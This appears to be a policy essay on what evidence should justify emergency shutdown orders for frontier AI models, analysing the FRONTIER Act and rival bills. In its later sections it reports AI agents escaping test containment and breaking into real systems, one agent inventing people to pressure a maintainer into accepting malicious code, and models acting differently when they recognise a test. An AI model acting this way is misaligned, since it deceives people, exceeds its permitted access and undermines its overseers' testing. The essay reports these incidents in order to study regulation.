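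They are right that a figure such as 5% should not decide policy merely because an expert offers it. But a government that rejects safeguards with a break-even probability of 2% is acting as though the true probability were lower, even if it never makes an estimate. Their preferred test would also exclude a cheap precaution that was useful only in a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 have begun to provide past cases, at least of small failures, but counting escapes from test environments does little to show how often one would become a disaster.

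Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that regulators have long acted on risks they could not quantify. The rulings on leaded gasoline and on heptachlor and chlordane largely support him. But in each case the agency had evidence that the substance had physically harmed people or animals at some dose. Officials who feared an AI-assisted pandemic could cite test results and attempted misuse, but they would have to infer more of the steps between that evidence and mass death. The precedents therefore support regulating a risk that has not been quantified more strongly than they support regulating one with no demonstrated route to harm.

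In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein examines what a regulator should do when it can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. He discusses the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks the rule can be reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much, but he does not recommend it for general use.

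In the invented case of the $50 billion misuse, safeguards that cost $200 million and cut the damage by 20% have a worst-case loss of $40.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for doing nothing, so under maximin they are the better choice however unlikely the misuse is. But a total ban costing $40 billion a year would rank even higher, because its worst-case loss is $200 million smaller. The rule is therefore defensible for cheap measures but absurd for very expensive ones. It also fails if both choices could end in catastrophe. Winter and Bullock argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so holding it back has a terrible worst case too.

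Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy restrictions while the risks are poorly understood, but prepare by hiring experts, securing access to information, and giving agencies flexible powers they can use if it becomes clear that AI poses an intolerable risk. Building such institutions takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will start too late. The "radical" part of their proposal is that they would accept almost any cost to taxpayers, reasoning that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money many times over.

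Their approach deals well with ignorance about which rules will be needed, but the argument for nearly unlimited spending relies on the kind of guessed probability that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. It also postpones the hardest question, which is when to impose restrictions. The word "clear" suggests a high threshold, but a legislature would still have to turn it into a statutory trigger. Bullock welcomed California's November recommendations, including the limits on recursive self-improvement, which he had not expected. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which is a selection of praise and omits critics' reactions.

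### Agreement on gathering evidence, dispute over using it

Almost everyone in this dispute supports some form of disclosure, incident reporting and testing. Bommasani and his co-authors called for evaluations and incident reporting in 2024, although Casper and colleagues note that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised SB 53 because it would "help us all have better data", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI did not endorse that bill, but in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it asks governments to adopt common transparency rules and strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release.

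This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because these measures require little of companies that already did much of the work voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that modest state bills modelled on industry practice had become law while the most ambitious ones had failed. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. Such laws may well spread further unless Congress overrides them, but their popularity does not show that they are enough.

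The sides disagree about what a regulator may do with the evidence. Casper and colleagues would let scientific uncertainty count against restrictions in some cases, and Bommasani's group would require a high standard of evidence for the most committal restrictions. California's new proposals would let officials impose binding standards and order shutdowns, so someone would have to decide how bad a test result must be before officials act, and what happens when a developer has no result to show. Under SB 53, a missing assessment can lead to a fine, but the model stays available.

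It is also unsettled who will control the auditors. Johnson reports that Rif Saurous, of the evaluation organisation METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The November proposals suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies, but according to Bullock they leave the Legislature to decide who selects and pays them. If the companies do both, a regulator could have reason to doubt reassuring test results, however many it receives.

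## Emergency powers over AI models in the bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would let a federal official shut down an AI model in an emergency, a power that California's agencies want for the state. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has detailed rules on who may stop a model and for how long, but very few on how good the evidence must be. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

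Officials had already stopped a model without such a law. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

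### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no minimum probability, which matters more here than in California because it would help determine whether a model stayed in use.

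The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." These words describe the risk, not the harm. Read literally, the definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model creates today, even if the disaster is years away, so "imminent" adds almost nothing. Courts have read the word similarly in hazardous waste cases. One of the bill's procedural rules also supports this reading. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before acting, and may skip this step only if the risk is so imminent that there is no time for it, which implies that some imminent risks do leave time.

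A developer would reply that Congress had no reason to define "imminent" separately if the word had no effect. Under the bill, auditors also refer a dangerous model to the Secretary only when the risk is imminent, which implies that some catastrophic risks are not. Both readings are plausible, and judges would choose between them without deferring to the Secretary. The developer's reading might require signs that a disaster was on its way before an order could be issued, while the other would allow an order against a model with a small, continuing chance of disaster.

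### Acting first and proving it later

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.

To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary could therefore keep a model out of use for up to 135 days with one full finding, counting the provisional order. The developer has no right to a second hearing when the order is renewed, but can go to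 court or ask the Secretary to lift it.

Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, judges might never examine it. This gap is serious because 45 days could be a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

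### "Adequate evidence"

Section 8 sets almost no requirements for the quality of the evidence. The written finding must give its "factual basis" and the "principal reasons" for it. It need not include a capability evaluation, an estimate of probability or a comparison with other models, and the bill sets no standard of proof.

A technical assessment is required before a finding only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", and section 8 doesn't require anyone to publish methods. A Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish them, because published methods create extra work and let the developer check the finding against them. Even when methods have been published, a provisional order can come before the assessment.

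At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define adequate evidence, but federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor during an investigation. They define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would need much less evidence than the "more likely than not" standard that the benzene plurality demanded. The standard would be closer to the one EPA must meet to order tests of a chemical, even though the Secretary's order could stop a product entirely.

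The Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing, or appoints the officer who conducts it, so the official who issued the order would judge whether the evidence for it was adequate. But the developer gets access to everything the Secretary relied on, which should prevent the kind of secrecy that caused EPA's order for tests on quail to fail.

In court, the developer would have to show that a final order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The bill does not mention substantial evidence. Judges defer heavily to agencies' predictions at the frontiers of science, so a Secretary who explained a final order carefully would probably win most disputes about the facts. The developer's lawyers would have a better chance disputing the meaning of "imminent".

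### Weighing a model's benefits against its risks

The FRONTIER Act sets a separate standard for routine audits of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. The auditor assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that each model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

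This resembles the break-even rule, but it compares a model's total benefits with its total expected damage, rather than each safeguard's cost with the damage it would avert. Suppose a model brings $30 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would avert $5 billion of expected damage, but the model would pass without it. Under the break-even rule, that safeguard would be worth having if the probability of the damage were anything above 0.02%.

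The benchmark also allows more useful models to be more dangerous. Regulators accept this for medicines, tolerating worse side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill. But patients who risk a drug's side effects also get its benefits, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have used the model. Because the benchmark includes anticipated benefits, an optimistic sales forecast could also make a dangerous model look acceptable.

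The bill requires auditors to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if they find that it fails the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives auditors some reason to report problems, which should partly offset the pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

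A model could pass its audit and still receive an emergency order, because Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to consider the model's benefits. EPA, by contrast, must consider a pesticide's benefits before suspending it. The Secretary would have no emergency power over a model that failed its audit but didn't present an imminent risk.

### The rival proposals

Other proposals have different triggers. The accounts published by early December contain little detail about who would have to prove the danger or how long an order would last. Some of the wording below comes from press reports.

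| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security |
| Senate talks, September | "Unsafe" models | The federal government; agency unclear |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Imminent, catastrophic risks | Commerce Department |
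| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | "Dangerous" models; exact words unclear | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to build controls that can slow, suspend or shut down their models, and to report incidents. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use those controls on systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)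 describes the targets more loosely, as models the government "deems too dangerous". A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Loss of control is a better trigger than a forecast of 50 deaths in that it is much easier to prove, because investigators can confirm it from records. But Roll Call reports that the bill lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents to cover, so much of the threshold would depend on later rules.

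In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and a court can decide whether it did so without having to predict a disaster. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that a bipartisan bill might appear within a week. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

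Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That complaint is unfair if it means that people must die before the government can act, because the threshold describes the size of the feared incident. A better objection is that an official certain that a model would kill 40 people could not use the emergency power. This objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act.

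Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. The FRONTIER Act has a similar feature, in that Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

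Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It would create an Office of AI Security, widen incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.

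Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Serious" suggests a lower bar than a catastrophe with more than 50 victims, while "immediate" may be stricter about timing than "present or impending". The announcement promises due process but does not specify who would bear the burden of proof. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which suggests developers would at least have to produce evidence before release.

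### What happened in December

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of three serious bills now available. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities.

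The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. It also means that for up to 18 months the Secretary could halt a model without evidence from the embedded evaluators who are supposed to show whether halting it is justified.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also new that week, would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under a licensing law like this, missing evidence counts against the developer, as it does against the maker of a new drug. Emergency powers would then matter mainly for models that officials have already approved or that a company is using internally.

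None of these bills had become law by 4 December. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, had wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. Separately, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

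### Whether states could still act on weaker evidence

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. If Congress sets a demanding threshold for evidence and preempts the states, nobody may be able to act on weaker evidence. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

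The July bill was narrower. It limited preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, defends a uniform standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

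California could argue that the July bill leaves it free to order a shutdown, because shutdown orders are not on the list of preempted functions and the rule that makes section 8 the exclusive power binds only federal officials. But the state would lose its own audits and incident reports, which are the best sources of evidence for such an order. State attorneys general could ask for the federal reports, but they would then depend on what federal law required developers to disclose.

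The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined a coalition that asked the Senate on 16 September for binding federal standards that states could exceed. By December, supporters of this approach were winning the argument. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills preempts stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift". Under these bills, a state could act where federal officials lacked the evidence to do so. But one state's mistake could affect the whole country if a developer could not reliably separate that state's users from everyone else. Roughly the same problem arose in June with separating users by nationality.

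### The objection that imminence comes too late

An emergency power limited to imminent risks may be usable only when it is too late to help. Nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied it, and there may be no clear warning before a disaster. A short order can also be worth issuing even when harm is unlikely during the period it covers. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each month of causing $50 billion of damage. Over 45 days the chance is about 0.75%, so it would be hard to call the disaster imminent. The expected damage is still about $375 million, and an order that eliminated the risk for those 45 days would be justified if it cost less than that.

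Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that its definition covers a present risk, no matter how distant the harm, though this depends on how judges read "imminent". They can also answer that the Secretary could act against a model during development, before anyone outside the company could copy it. Officials would have to learn about the danger in time, and the bill helps by requiring developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

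They can also say that a drastic power with little advance procedure should be used only when there is no time for a slower process. This is right when a slower process exists, as it does for pesticides. If EPA cannot show that a pesticide is an imminent hazard, it can still cancel the registration after a full hearing. The July FRONTIER Act has no comparable procedure for withdrawing a model that is dangerous but not imminently so, and Hashim and colleagues write that the revised version still has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act largely avoid the objection because officials could block an unsafe model before its release without declaring an emergency.

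### The objection that vague triggers invite abuse

Bureau of AI makes the opposite criticism. It calls phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" "standards of judgment, not measurements", and warns that officials would have to interpret them under pressure. A Secretary could misuse that discretion to punish a company that had offended the administration or to help that company's competitors. The Secretary might extract concessions without issuing an order, just by threatening a 45-day suspension that no court can promptly review.

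A purely numerical trigger would be hard to write well, because developers could train their models to stay just below a fixed test score and the test might be obsolete within a year. EPA has worked for decades with a similarly vague standard, "imminent hazard", and the DCPA order was its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. That record is only partly reassuring, since courts had years to settle the phrase's meaning and few pesticides matter as much to national politics as a frontier model does.

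The FRONTIER Act relies on procedure to prevent abuse. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of an order, publish final orders, explain what would end them, and present materially different facts before repeating a provisional order. The exclusivity rule, which critics dislike in Anthropic's draft, also gives some protection against arbitrary orders because it stops other officials from using a different law to avoid these limits. But the rule applies only when officials act substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A department that described its concern as a lesser security risk could still try to use export controls, as Commerce did in June, without meeting any of section 8's requirements. The bill would therefore require more justification from officials who claimed a catastrophic risk than from those who claimed a lesser one.

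## How the present evidence on AI would fare under each standard

Congress has yet to decide how good the evidence for an emergency order must be, but officials who wanted to issue one in December 2026 would have had plenty to cite. On cyberattacks, a government laboratory had just seen two OpenAI models take over a hardened network. The evidence on biological weapons was thinner, and two of the best experiments had conflicting results. AI agents had escaped their developers' control and broken into real systems, though without causing serious damage.

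### Cyberattack: 23 successes in 23 completed runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

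The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built a vulnerable route into its earlier ranges but not into this one. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

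Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this particular network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. Its performance on other networks is much less certain. No security team was watching, so the test could not show whether defenders would have noticed the attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, which matters because the goal was a password. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network. This in effect gave them a foothold from the start, so the runs are better evidence of their ability to move through a network than to break into one.

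In other ways the task was harder than a real attack, because the models had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Irregular, a company that also tests models for security risks, found a smaller jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol find flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and neither model solved an "elite" challenge.

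The largest gap in this evidence concerns ordinary use, because AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. But OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems unaided, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

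### Biological weapons: better answers, little change in the laboratory

Two controlled studies published in February 2026 compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested both groups on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

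*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. A later analysis of the pooled data estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

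This trial was too small to be evidence of safety, though industry could cite it that way. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Chief Judge Clark made the same objection to the formaldehyde industry's studies of workers. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced several times by the end of 2026.

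The two studies are compatible, because a model can correct a novice's plan without giving the novice steady hands or the experience to notice that a culture is contaminated. Laboratory skill therefore seems to have remained a barrier in 2025, and regulators have no public trial showing whether it still is.

Companies have other evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse, which it did not notice at the time.

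### Loss of control: real break-ins, little damage

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face, followed by the June breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". CyberScoop describes another case, in which an error in a test that Irregular was running gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet. The models exploited a real website, apparently treating it as part of the test.

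Other organisations had similar experiences. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

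Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than four unrelated incidents would be. But in the accidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a capable agent kept pursuing a task after a mistake had removed the barrier containing it.

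These incidents are a long way from a catastrophe. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

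### The verdicts

The table applies the tests from the earlier cases to each body of evidence. The verdicts are predictions, because judges wrote those tests for cases about chemicals, drugs and fibres.

| Test | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| More-than-theoretical basis (enough to order tests) | Met | Met | Met |
| Not purely hypothetical (the EU minimum) | Met | Met | Met |
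| Suggestive cumulative evidence (leaded gasoline) | Met | Probably met | Met for break-ins; close for catastrophe |
| Significant risk (benzene) | Met without safeguards; close with them | Probably not met | Close for break-ins; not met for catastrophe |
| Imminent hazard (pesticides) | Probably met without safeguards; probably not with them | Not met | Probably met only for badly contained testing |

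The evidence in every column easily meets the standards in the top two rows. Judge Wald let EPA order tests of a chemical based on flawed animal studies and some spilled drums, and every column has better evidence than that. The EU minimum excludes only conjecture, although the European Commission would need more than the minimum to withdraw a model.

Cyberattack is a close case under the benzene test because the AISI runs used a model without safeguards. That version matters if thieves copy the model, an approved customer misuses it, or someone gets around the filters. At the median cost, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. If safeguards and human defenders defeated 99% of them, about six networks would still fall. The 99% is invented, and the real figure is what a regulator would most need to know. The benzene plurality allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions that reputable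 scientists support, and OpenAI's "Critical" rating would help justify one. A regulator who relied on the AISI report alone might lose, but would probably win after also testing how often the filters fail.

An immediate suspension would be harder to defend under the pesticide test, which weighs likely near-term harm against what users would lose. GPT-6.2 Astra helps defenders find and repair flaws, and AISI got its results under conditions that ordinary users do not have. Both objections to suspension would weaken if OpenAI proposed to release the model without safeguards. Criminals constantly attack company networks, so the regulator could conclude with little speculation that some of them would use the model.

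The evidence on biological weapons would probably meet the standard that judges applied to leaded gasoline, when they let EPA combine inconclusive studies that pointed the same way. The strong result on computer tasks, the weak tendency in the laboratory and the attempts that Anthropic blocked support one another. The trial's main result weighs against them, as does a 2024 RAND exercise in which access to an LLM made little difference to teams planning an attack. The evidence seems enough to justify requiring filters, which are a small burden for most users, but it would be a weak basis for withdrawing a model from everyone.

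The same evidence would probably fail the benzene test, because nobody can show that a significant risk is more likely than not. OSHA designed its benchmark, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death over a 45-year working life, for a known group of exposed workers, and it makes little sense for a rare event that could strike anyone. Applied to all 340 million Americans, it comes to about 7,600 deaths a year. A pandemic that killed a million people would meet that average if it had about a 0.76% chance of happening each year. An attack that killed 50 people, the figure in several of the AI bills, would have to happen about 150 times a year.

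For loss of control, the outcome under the benzene test depends on which harm the regulator names. Further break-ins are likely if companies keep testing agents in the same way. It is less clear that they amount to a significant risk. Most have done little damage, but the Medicare breach shows that a break-in can reach a sensitive government system. For catastrophe, the METR review could support either side. If the regulator had the burden of proof, as OSHA did, Anthropic could quote the finding that the risk was probably low. If the company had the burden, as pesticide makers do, the regulator could quote the finding that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate.

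The only activity that comes close to an imminent hazard is running highly capable agents on the open internet with filters off and nobody watching. AISI treated it as one, stopping every run within an hour of the alarm and disabling internal access to its most capable models. A regulator could plausibly suspend such testing until the tester had controls in place, which would only delay the work.

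### Where the comparison with toxicology strains

Toxicologists can usually name the harm in advance. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is and how it affects patients, so they only have to find how likely it is at each dose. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong. This goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which only the probabilities are unknown. Their argument applies better to loss of control than to cyberattacks, which insurers and police have been counting for decades.

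AI also has no dose-response curve, which toxicologists use to estimate harm at low exposure from results at high exposure. Computing effort resembles a dose in some ways. In April AISI plotted how many of the 32 steps of a simulated attack each model completed as it used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. But this curve measures what a model achieves, not how many people get hurt. It can also jump from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. In the formaldehyde case, the Consumer Product Safety Commission at least assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, which let it estimate the risk to people in houses from results in rats. No comparable assumption lets regulators estimate a model's risk in public use from tests with its safeguards off.

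A model's ability to carry out attacks also causes harm only if someone decides to use it, whereas benzene causes leukaemia whatever anyone intends. Attackers and defenders both learn from published results. After the AISI report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test may therefore have reduced the danger it measured, while EPA's studies of DCPA did not change the chemical's toxicity.

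A more awkward difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The problem also affects the incidents, because AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting on real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, the episode is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive, though the maintainer was in just as much danger.

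AI capabilities are advancing so quickly that evidence can go out of date before a regulator acts on it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would grow about 34-fold during a two-year hearing. Tests can also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. However, AISI needed only 10 to 13 November to test GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release, so a regulator with a suitable test range ready could have had results before the public had the model.

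The last difficulty is that developers control access to much of the evidence. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and it missed the fourth until August, when it was assembling files for METR. No outsider could have run that search without the company's cooperation. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports the same concern from a survey of national security practitioners.

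Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to share what it learns. METR spent part of the autumn studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. That reason is plausible, and a regulator might also want to keep the information from rivals. But an agency that based an order on METR's conclusion could not show a court most of the evidence behind it. It would be closer to EPA's position in the quail case, which the agency lost over unpublished reasons, than to its position on the climate finding, which rested on studies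 anyone could read.

### Attempts to put a number on the risk

The simplest method is to ask people. In an exercise with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI, the worried specialists put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom had strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. An ordinary average of the two is about 10%, but a geometric average, which suits numbers that differ by large multiples, is about 1.5%. A regulator could therefore change the estimate almost sevenfold just by choosing how to average.

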